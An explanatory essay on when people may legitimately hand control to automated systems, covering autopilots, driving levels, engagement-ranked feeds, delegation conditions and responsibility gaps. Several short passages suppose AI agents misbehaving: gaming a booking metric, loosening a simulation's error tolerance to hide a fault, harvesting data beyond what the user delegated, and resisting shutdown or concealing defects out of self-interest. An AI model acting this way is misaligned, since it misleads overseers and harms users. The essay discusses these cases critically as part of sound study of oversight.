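# When people may hand control to automated systems, and how attention-capturing design undermines the handover

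## What does it mean to hand control to an automated system?

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did before or could have done. People use it to fly aircraft, steer cars, handle paperwork and choose what to read and watch. Each use moves some control from a person to a system. Sometimes the system does only the physical work, and sometimes it also chooses what to do.

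Definitions of automation differ on whether a human must once have performed the function. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, counts a function as automated when a device independently does what a human used to do. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a wider definition, recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, that requires only that a human could conceivably carry out the function. The wider definition suits software that sorts millions of videos for a single viewer, since no human ever did that task.

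Two examples will recur. In the first, an airline pilot selects a heading and engages the autopilot. The autopilot repeatedly compares the aircraft's actual heading with the selected one and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference, until the pilot selects a new heading or disconnects it. In the second, someone opens a video app and watches a clip. When the clip ends or the viewer swipes it away, software picks another and plays it. Both systems make choices that the person could have made, such as when to bank left or which clip to watch next. But the autopilot follows a heading the pilot selected, while the viewer may not have given the app any instructions.

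### Tools, advice, delegation and complete handover

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) begins with a hammer because its user keeps full control, deciding where each blow lands and understanding why the tool works. As tools grow into complex systems, people hand over control of basic operations, and then the job of following the rules as well. A self-driving car, for example, has to obey traffic law without a driver to remember it. In the most extreme case, the system replaces the person.

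A system that only gives advice is close to a simple tool like a hammer. A navigation app proposes a route, but the driver still steers and can ignore the suggestion. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, calls such systems assistive, because they support a decision and leave the action to the human. Agentic systems act on the user's behalf, often over many steps. A chatbot is agentic if it books a table for the user, rather than only suggesting a restaurant as an assistive one would.

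Delegation means giving another party authority to act or choose on one's behalf while keeping the right to direct, check and end the arrangement. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a person's online accounts, includes revocability and limited scope in its definition because delegation without revocation starts to look like transferring the account. In a complete handover, the person keeps no such right or has no practical chance to use it. A car's airbag, for example, fires in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone in the car to approve or stop it.

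These arrangements differ partly in who checks the result. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) lists four possibilities: the person who delegates can keep verifying the result, leave that to the delegate, give it to a third party, or drop it altogether. A pilot who never looks at the heading indicator has dropped the check, even if the flight manual requires it.

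The same two authors distinguish closed delegation, where the delegate only carries out a fully specified action, from open delegation, where it receives a goal and works out the means. An instruction to hold a heading of 270 degrees is nearly closed, while "Find me something to watch" is about as open as a request can be. Instructions to AI agents also tend to be fairly open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who tells an agent to fix a piece of code also gives it a good deal of discretion about how to do so.

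### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much control people have handed to a computer comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how operators control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints its ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it presents every option, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if it "decides to". At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

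If the person does nothing, a level 5 system does not act, but a level 6 system proceeds. A row of thumbnails under a finished video is at about level 3. A ten-second countdown to the next episode, with a cancel button, is at level 6, though the same software may choose the videos in both cases.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions, because a single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of the task have been automated. The functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. An autopilot in heading mode takes its own readings, calculates the error and moves the controls, while the pilot chooses where to fly. A video feed automates all four functions. It records what the viewer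 does, predicts what they will do next, selects a clip and plays it, leaving the viewer to watch, skip or stop.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to a single line running from human control to machine control, because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He would put automation and human control on two separate axes, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. A modern camera, for example, automates a great deal, yet its user still rightly feels in charge of the picture. Sheridan, too, later remarked with some surprise on how seriously people had taken the published levels.

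In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only monitor. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### Who must watch the road

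Cars have their own, more practical scale. SAE International, the vehicle industry's engineering body, defines it in its 2021 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work of watching and driving differently between the driver and the system.

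| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road | When the person must drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, constantly | Whenever safety needs it, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | The system; the driver may look away but must stay available | When the feature requests it |
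| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | The system | Never, while the feature is operating |

The sharpest division is between Levels 2 and 3, as SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) noted. At Level 2 and below, the human still does part of the driving, which includes watching the road. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, offers the rule of thumb that a person who is supposed to pay attention is still driving, even if their hands and feet are idle. At Level 3, nobody in the car has to watch the road, but someone must be awake, in the driver's seat and able to take over on request.

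A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one vehicle can operate at different levels during one trip. It also describes what the person is supposed to do under the design, regardless of what they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it, so no handover has formally taken place even though nobody is watching the road.

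Autopilots and driving systems are both safety-critical automation, meaning automation whose failure can kill or injure people. Fisher and colleagues also include automation whose failure can seriously damage property or the environment. A wrong clip in a video feed causes no such harm in the moment, which is one reason nobody has drawn up a comparable table of who must monitor the feed.

### Feeds, engagement and attention-capturing design

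A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as songs, products, news stories or other people's posts, by predicting how the user will respond. A feed is the stream of items the system produces. *Bridging Systems* (2023) gives the Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage as examples of recommender systems.

The software can only predict responses that it can measure, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. These measurements are usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behaviour that arises in normal use of a platform and is supposed to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The word therefore describes what a person did without explaining why. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply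 to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation. Both count as engagement, as does an hour spent watching a lecture that the viewer will remember for years.

Attention-capturing design covers features that prolong use or restart it. Infinite scroll keeps loading items so the page never ends. Autoplay starts another video without the user choosing it. Notifications bring back users who have left, and a feed ranked by engagement puts first whatever seems most likely to keep them there. Search boxes and playlists work the opposite way, because users have to decide what they want before anything appears.

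Researchers often define attention capture in terms that criticise it. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, describes it as trapping users into staying longer than they intended. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) defines this type of "dark pattern" by its manipulation of users against their best interests. These criteria differ, because a person can intend to do something that is bad for them. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) summarises a typology of eleven patterns, some of which deceive users (a fake social notification) while others merely tempt them (a "guilty pleasure" recommendation). The broader definition, prolonging or restarting use, is neutral and also covers a flood warning on a phone, which restarts use.

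### Reliance, habit and addiction

People say they "depend on" their satnav or are "addicted to" their phone, but these two phrases cover at least half a dozen different conditions. Reliance is the mildest. A driver in an unfamiliar city relies on a navigation app by following its directions to the destination without working out the route on a map. Overreliance is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, as when the same driver follows the app past a "road closed" sign. Ideally, trust matches the system's ability, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls trust calibration. Calibration also fails when a person trusts a good system too little.

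Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked. A shopkeeper who used to add up the till receipts by hand stops after a year in which the software never made a mistake. The totals may still be right tomorrow, but there is less chance that anyone will notice if they are wrong.

The remaining terms concern people's control over their own conduct. A habit is a response, learned by repetition, that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, such as reaching for one's phone when the lift doors close. Many habits are harmless or useful, like fastening a seat belt. A self-control problem is using something more than one would choose on reflection or in advance. For example, someone sits down at ten to watch one episode and keeps watching until one in the morning, though at dinner they would have rejected that plan. This can happen once, without a habit.

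Behavioural addiction is a much stronger term, meaning loss of control over an activity that continues despite serious harm and impairs daily life. An example is a man who has lost his savings betting online and is close to losing his job, but keeps betting after several attempts to stop. Long hours or regret alone would not meet that description.

Overreliance involves a mistaken belief about the machine, but someone watching videos on an app late at night need not be mistaken about anything and may know what the app will do next.

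### Why a feed counts as delegation

Someone scrolling through videos can be said to delegate to the feed, even though they appointed no assistant and set no task. The feed finds, chooses and plays videos, which the viewer would otherwise have to do. Television schedulers also decided what came next, and nobody called watching television delegation. The comparison half works, but a feed uses a record of each viewer's activity to choose for that viewer, whereas a scheduler picks one programme for the whole audience.

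Handing control to an automated system comes close to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, which involves no request or agreement. A person wants a result, believes that another party can produce it and will do so in time, prefers to get it that way, and so intends not to do the job personally. The other party need not be capable of thought. They reserve the term strict delegation for cases with an explicit agreement. A pilot who selects a heading and engages the autopilot comes nearer to strict delegation, although a machine cannot literally agree to anything.

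A viewer meets most of the conditions for weak delegation. The viewer wants something to watch, expects the app to supply it and would rather not search. The last condition, that the viewer aims to leave the choice to software, is less certain. Many viewers never form that aim, because the next clip starts before they have thought about what to watch. They give up choosing what comes next, often without deciding to. They can still skip a clip, search for something else or close the app, and this ability to step in separates delegation from a complete handover.

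Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of delegation also fits feeds imperfectly, because they expressly leave aside delegates with goals of their own, and the company that owns a feed has such goals. Economists study this situation as the principal–agent problem, in which the party doing the work has different motives from the party who delegated it.

None of this makes the arrangement legitimate. Mateescu holds that people cannot legitimately delegate by passively using a system or accepting a platform's general terms. This objection concerns authorisation, the first of Mateescu's five conditions for legitimate delegation, and it applies only if the viewer has handed something over.

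## What makes a handover of control legitimate?

A person who hires an accountant will probably get a better tax return than they could prepare alone, but they lose some control over what goes into it. The client hires the accountant because the accountant knows more about tax, but this difference in knowledge also makes it hard for the client to tell good work from bad. Mateescu treats this trade-off between expertise and control as the basic tension in delegation, whether to a person or a machine.

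The principal–agent problem makes this worse. For example, an accountant (the agent) who bills by the hour has a reason to work slowly, even if the client (the principal) wants the work done quickly. Tomašev and colleagues note that such an agent may also withhold information. Principals usually respond by specifying what the agent may do, demanding reports and paying for results.

Only part of this carries over to software. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, keep the limits and the reports but drop the assumption that the agent has interests that incentives can align. An AI agent may still have dispositions that diverge from what the user asked for. If developers score an AI travel agent on completed bookings, it may learn to book flights that users wouldn't choose on reflection.

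The company behind the software does have ordinary interests. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that visits websites on a user's behalf and also collects training data from them for its model provider. The paper treats this data collection as wrongdoing because the user never delegated it.

Delegation between people also depends on a lot of unspoken understanding. A manager can set a goal, let an employee work unsupervised and review the result, because the employee has learned what matters to the organisation and the manager can check by asking. Baum and colleagues point out that conversation with an AI agent doesn't guarantee this shared understanding, so the user has to spell out in advance much that an employee would already know.

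### Mateescu's five conditions

Mateescu calls delegation legitimate if it is compatible with human agency, meaning that people can still supervise, revise and judge what a system does for them. This requires five conditions, each of which can fail in a different way.

Authorisation requires that users can choose which activities to delegate and can later change or revoke that choice. It fails when a system gets its authority from default settings or from consent so broad that the user had no real say.

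Bounded scope means clear limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted tasks or a point at which the system must ask the user again. It fails when the system does more than the user understood or agreed to. This is more likely when agents bring in other agents, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. For example, an agent that uses a second agent to compare hotel prices has no reason to give it the user's credit card details.

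For oversight to be intelligible, users must be able to work out what the system did, why, and under what authority. They don't need to understand its internal architecture. A short activity log may be enough, but ten thousand entries that nobody can follow would not be.

Contestability is the user's ability to interrupt, revise or reverse what the system does. Users need it even when nothing malfunctions, because a system can follow its instructions consistently and still do something they would reject in the circumstances. For example, an assistant told to keep Friday afternoons free might decline an invitation to a funeral. A handover doesn't meet this condition if the system's actions become final as soon as it takes them.

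The last condition is preserving practical human capacities, because someone who delegates a kind of task for years may lose the ability to judge the results. Mateescu applies all five conditions to Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that books tables and buys tickets in the background. The user starts each delegation, which covers a particular task, but it is unclear whether people who rely on the feature for years will keep their judgement.

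### Tracking and tracing

A system could meet all five conditions and still do its job badly or for someone else's benefit. Mateescu doesn't present the list as exhaustive, and an older account of human control covers part of what it leaves out.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started with weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. A person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. The two philosophers drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this into two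 necessary conditions for controlling a machine.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its correct answers concealed the fact that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

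A system can also track small reasons but miss large ones. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields correctly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that role but overestimate the weapon. This doesn't meet the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

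A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon. Legitimate delegation likewise concerns the relation between a user and a system, so a burglar could legitimately delegate lock-picking to a robot.

### Competence, and a list of eight

A legitimate handover also requires a competent system. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) summarises work by John Lee and Katrina See, who found three bases for trust in automation: how well it performs, how it works and what its makers intend it to do. Mateescu's oversight condition covers how it works, and tracking bears on its purpose, but neither covers performance. Users need evidence of performance because their impressions can mislead them. Tomašev and colleagues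 note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. For aircraft and cars, certification is meant to provide much of the evidence users need.

Put together, these sources yield eight conditions. The list is a synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it as a whole.

| Condition | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The user chose to hand over this kind of activity | A default setting grants the power |
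| Bounded scope | Limits on what the system may do, how much and for how long | Its activity spreads past what the user agreed to |
| Shared goal | The system pursues what the user wants on reflection | It serves another party's aim, or a poor measure of the user's |
| Shown competence | Evidence that it does this task well enough in these conditions | Trust rests on an impressive demonstration |
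| Intelligible oversight | The user can find out what it did and why | Nobody can follow the chain of actions |
| Contest and withdrawal | The user can stop or reverse actions and end the arrangement | Actions become final before anyone can object |
| Preserved human capacity | People keep the skills they need to supervise and judge | Those skills fade from lack of practice |
| Someone answerable | An identifiable person or organisation understands the system and must answer for it | Everyone involved can point to someone else |

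The shared goal condition is narrower than tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, whereas a shared goal means the user's goal, within limits that others may set. For example, a driving system should follow traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry.

### How the task changes the demands

Delegating a bank transfer calls for different safeguards than delegating a playlist. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and four are directly relevant to the conditions for a legitimate handover.

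One proposal bases an agent's access on criticality, meaning how bad a failure would be. Trusted agents could hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the result. Drafting an email and sending it involve almost the same work, but the user can still delete a draft. People must be able to contest an irreversible action before it happens, so Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to ask for explicit confirmation. DeBardeleben (2026) likewise argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the trust a system needs depends on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. Software that only reads and summarises logs needs much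 less scrutiny than software that can alter the machines producing them.

Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so the user needs either a delegate with a strong record or expensive oversight. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing such work until each piece is small enough to verify.

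Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on taste. No test can establish that a logo is compelling, so competence is harder to show in advance and the client has to keep reviewing drafts.

People who receive constant requests for approval start to approve them without thinking, so more checking isn't always better. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She gains little by delegating if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews general patterns, she may miss a message that reveals a colleague's unpublished results. They propose moving most of the oversight to before and after the work. She sets rules, values and when the agent must consult her, then inspects what it did and revises the rules.

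Designers may not be able to rely on users to ask for stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks and found no statistically significant link between how risky people thought a task was and how much of it they would delegate. Trust in the machine's ability and values was most strongly linked to delegation. On average, respondents didn't prefer full automation for any task. Each task had only about five responses per version of the survey, and the work predates today's agents, so the figures are a weak guide to current attitudes.

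### Two bookings for the same wedding

Suppose a woman has to attend a wedding in Lisbon. She tells an agent to book a return flight and two nights in a hotel for at most €700, and her permission expires at midnight. An update to her brother's shopping assistant switches on a setting that lets it complete purchases with the card saved in his account. The assistant finds the wedding in his calendar and books him a trip.

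She authorised a purchase and he did not, although he may once have accepted terms that allowed for new features. Her delegation is also narrow, while his is restricted only by his card limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a technical version of her arrangement. A user called Alice issues a digital credential that lets one particular agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential then expires, so Alice doesn't have to remember to cancel it.

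The spending limit does less to ensure that the agent shares her goal. If the agent's maker earns commission from a hotel chain, the agent could stay under €700 and still pick the wrong hotel. Her brother has the same problem, and the company that switched on the setting may profit when he buys things. Giving an agent permission also doesn't show that it is competent. Before using the agent, she could check its record on similar trips, including whether it leaves enough time for connections. Her brother had no reason to check because he didn't know he was delegating anything.

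Afterwards she receives a summary of what the agent booked and which cheaper options it rejected, while he learns about his trip from a bank statement. If the fares are non-refundable, neither of them can undo the booking, so her agent should have asked her before paying. She can stop by not using the agent again, but he has to find the setting first.

Delegating a single booking will not erode anyone's skills. But after ten years of delegating every trip, either of them might no longer know what a reasonable fare to Lisbon is, and the summary would then be of little use.

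If something goes wrong with her booking, she can be expected to explain her instructions, and the provider to explain what the agent did with them. His case should be simpler because the company changed the setting, but the company, the bank and the airline may each refer him to one of the others.

### Is a click on terms of service authorisation?

Mateescu's answer is no if the click only accepts a platform's general conditions. But the form of the consent can't be the whole problem, because people often authorise things without any formal step. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, treats a knowing handover as tacit authorisation. Someone who gets into a self-driving car and gives it a destination has authorised it to drive there.

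Whether the user knew what they were handing over matters more. Clicking "buy this flight for €310" authorises the purchase. Accepting forty pages of terms, including a clause that features may change, may create a valid contract, but it is almost no evidence that the brother wanted an assistant to spend his money. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns robots working in groups, uses the term "consent gap" for this kind of failure, in which no identifiable consent, from a human or a delegate, covers the specific action.

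Requiring users to approve every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Consent to a kind of action should be enough, provided the user can tell which actions it covers. *Delegation Rights* also limits an agent's powers over an account to those its user already had.

Tomašev and colleagues would add consent screens that state an agent's reputation, abilities, permissions and degree of autonomy. They would also let users withdraw at any time, subject to the terms of the agreement or to exit penalties. However, a large enough penalty could keep users from withdrawing even when the agreement allows it.

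### Who answers for a system that bears no consequences?

Accountants know that they may lose the right to practise if they cheat a client. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that institutions rely on this kind of deterrent whenever they trust people with authority, and that no equivalent exists for an AI system. Engineers can retrain the system, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no career to lose. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

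An agent assigned to get a failed physics simulation to finish could loosen the error tolerance, which would complete the run but hide a real fault. A scientist might be tempted to do the same but would know that the shortcut could hurt them later. Training may make the agent less likely to take the shortcut, but it doesn't give the agent a personal stake in the result.

We hold an autopilot's makers and operators responsible, rather than the autopilot itself, and that seems to work. DeBardeleben thinks this comparison is partly right, but adds that a lawsuit after the event does not stop the agent from submitting the bad run. The liable organisation therefore has to put controls in place beforehand, such as narrow permissions, independent approval and a way to reverse changes. Giving the system itself something to lose could backfire, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival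 might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

So the answerable party has to be a person or an organisation. Some philosophers doubt that any person can fairly fill that role. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that responsibility requires control, and that nobody has enough control over a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings by then. Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. That would move responsibility back to the decision to sell them that way, which the manufacturer did control.

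Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued similarly that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argued that it would be unjust to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. But Sparrow had in mind machines that act on their own ends in a robust sense, and the argument is much weaker for an agent that books hotels.

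Porter starts from delegation and reaches the opposite conclusion. In one of her cases, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The car asks her to take over too late, and it hits the child. Jacinta had no control at that moment, but on Porter's account this doesn't excuse her, because giving up control is part of delegating. Porter traces responsibility back to everyone who made the decision to delegate: the regulators who approved the car, the developers who set its limits, and Jacinta, who started the trip. In her view, they are responsible even if none of them foresaw the harm.

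Porter distinguishes being responsible in this sense, meaning open to moral appraisal, from deserving blame. Her standard for blame is still strict, since people who delegated carefully can be blameworthy if their purpose didn't justify the risk to others. A convenient ride to the supermarket might not justify that risk, though many people who drive themselves there would also struggle to meet this standard.

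Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls it a mirage, because a machine that can't bear responsibility leaves all of it with designers, deployers and operators. This explains why the machine isn't to blame, but it doesn't address Matthias's doubt that those people had enough control. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "deflationists" who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that a gap is sometimes welcome because it spares people tragic choices.

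For delegation, the more useful idea is strict moral answerability, a term from Baum and colleagues. The person who delegates owes an explanation even if they weren't at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is a weaker requirement than blame, and most of Matthias's argument doesn't count against it. But it applies only if the person really had that opportunity. Jacinta could decide whether to use the car, but she couldn't inspect its sensors, so its makers have to answer for those.

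Otherwise the answerable person becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the researcher Madeleine Elish for someone who has no meaningful control and is there to absorb the liability. For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. If DeBardeleben is right, only a company behind the agent could accept that liability.

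### Which conditions are necessary, and which are matters of degree?

One test of whether a condition is necessary is whether a system could make up for failing it completely by doing very well on the others. Authorisation seems necessary by this test. Even if the brother's assistant found a better hotel than his sister's agent did, the brother would still be entitled to complain that nobody asked him. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient who authorised nothing, but that treatment isn't justified as delegation.

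A legitimate handover also seems to require that someone is answerable and that people can end the arrangement. If they can't end it, they have handed over control completely rather than delegated it. The requirement that people can contest individual actions is more flexible. For example, nobody can overrule an airbag as it fires, so objections have to come earlier, from regulators and buyers, or afterwards in court.

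A legitimate handover requires the system to share the user's goal to some minimum degree, but not completely. A system built entirely for someone else's purposes fails this requirement, while many human agents are acceptable even though they earn commission. It is particularly hard to decide how much divergence from the user's goal is tolerable in feeds that rank by engagement.

Scope, competence and oversight are matters of degree, and one can partly compensate for another. If a result is easy to verify, the user needs to know less about how the system produced it. A narrow scope makes it safer to try out an agent with a short track record. But even outstanding competence does not settle which decisions people should keep for themselves. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a common starting point for that question.

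The importance of preserved capacity varies the most from case to case. Mateescu counts it among the general conditions of legitimacy, but it seems to matter more when someone will need the skill again. Few people regret that owners of washing machines have forgotten how to use a washboard. But a pilot still needs to know how to land by hand, because the airline expects the pilot to take over when the autopilot disconnects.

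## Which decisions should people keep even if a machine decides better?

Suppose careful trials show that fewer patients die when a hospital's staff follow the drug doses recommended by software instead of those chosen by its doctors. If a doctor overrules the software because she prefers her own judgement, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. The case for handing over control is strongest in examples like this, and it doesn't depend on the machine having better values than the doctor, because she already wants her patients to survive and the software is just better at choosing doses that keep them alive.

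Raz's *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His theory is mostly about governments, but it makes the argument for the software precise and also sets a limit on it.

### Doing better by one's own reasons

Raz's central claim is the normal justification thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepted the authority's directives as binding than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.

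Two further theses go with it. The first is that directives should rest on reasons the person already has, so dosing software that favoured the hospital's preferred supplier would fail this test. The second is that a directive replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons, rather than adding one more consideration. A doctor who reconsidered every dose from scratch would bring back the errors that the software had removed. Some critics think it irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replied that people should override a rule only when it is clearly wrong, as a dose ten times the normal one presumably would be.

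This kind of authority varies by person and subject. A navigation app might have it over a tourist but not over a taxi driver who has worked in the city for thirty years.

Most software doesn't command anyone, so applying Raz's theory to it is a stretch. But *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes a passage in which Raz compares following an authority to taking advice or using technical devices. In each case people keep their "ultimate self-reliance", because they use their own judgement to decide what to follow.

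Raz added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable, meaning that people can form reliable beliefs about whether it meets the conditions. Even a machine that decides better therefore lacks legitimate authority if nobody can tell that it does. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out that in medicine, statistical studies and randomised trials can measure a system's accuracy over time. It is hard to imagine a trial showing that software chooses better careers for people. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) that people sometimes cannot settle whether an authority has improved their conduct, because what counts as right conduct is vague.

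The argument is also much stronger for handing over some decisions than for handing over all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that being willing to delegate every decision, whatever it is, requires near-perfect agreement in values. Even if the values match exactly, the person must defer completely to the agent's expectations. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite moderate disagreement in values, provided the agent is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the person. Clients already delegate to financial advisers in this way. A client who pays a fee of one percentage point a year still gains if the adviser's choices earn two points more than the client's own would.

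### When choosing matters more than choosing well

Raz's independence condition restricts the normal justification thesis. An authority can be legitimate on a matter only if deciding it correctly is more important than deciding it for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a team of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose. It might be better for Alf to choose his own friends, even if he chooses worse ones. The same could be true of choosing a present for a parent.

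On Kirby's reading, Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. A woman who decides to become a cellist gains new reasons to practise. Software might correctly predict that she would earn more and worry less as a dentist, but it could not make that commitment for her.

How much a decision matters in this way depends on the person. Placani describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member with no interest in water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the independence condition may fail for a member who considers the decision an important exercise of her autonomy. Placani also doubts that people can always compare the two values. For example, if an algorithm could cut someone's risk of divorce by a fifth by choosing the spouse, Raz's theory would give them no way to weigh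 a safer marriage against a freely chosen one.

The condition gives people a much stronger reason to keep decisions about their own lives than decisions about other people's. A patient could use it to defend refusing the treatment, but the doctor can't use it to defend overruling the dosing software, because her patients would bear the harm if she decided worse.

People seem to care about more than results. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents, participants separately judged how much work an agent should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should make the consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake. This is evidence of what people want to keep, but they may want to keep a decision for a bad reason, such as overrating their own skill.

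### Does an autonomous machine make its user less autonomous?

Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without human control. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy and note that bees and robot vacuum cleaners have it. Human autonomy requires more. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, divides it into authenticity, meaning that a person's beliefs and values are really their own, and agency, meaning that the person can act on them and has meaningful options.

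These are different properties, so more of one need not mean less of the other. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. John makes all the choices, but Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, because she asked him freely and knew what she was asking. Prunkl thinks the same reasoning applies to delegating a task to an AI system.

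Sarah might have had no time to shop, and so no real choice but to ask. Prunkl replies that everyone depends on electricity and on other people, and that dependence is a problem only if it is illegitimate or morally indefensible. A system can also reduce autonomy in other ways. An automated loan refusal can close off important options, and a recommendation algorithm can manipulate people into spending more time on a platform than they would approve of on reflection. In both cases the damage comes from how people design and use the system, not from its ability to run unsupervised.

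This seems right about groceries, but it is less clear when someone delegates many parts of their life. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that autonomy includes exercising self-determination as well as having the capacity for it. On their view, someone who could run their own life but never does lacks part of autonomy, even if nobody has coerced them. Sarah can delegate her shopping every week without much loss. If she also delegated her friendships, her politics and her choice of work, she would have little left to decide, even if each handover were voluntary.

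### When the decision binds other people

A person can let someone else choose her groceries, but she can't let them choose her neighbours' groceries. Prunkl mentions a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that humans should remain free to decide which decisions to delegate and to reverse that choice. The proposal doesn't specify who these humans are, who could be users, operators or citizens, and each answer would require very different arrangements.

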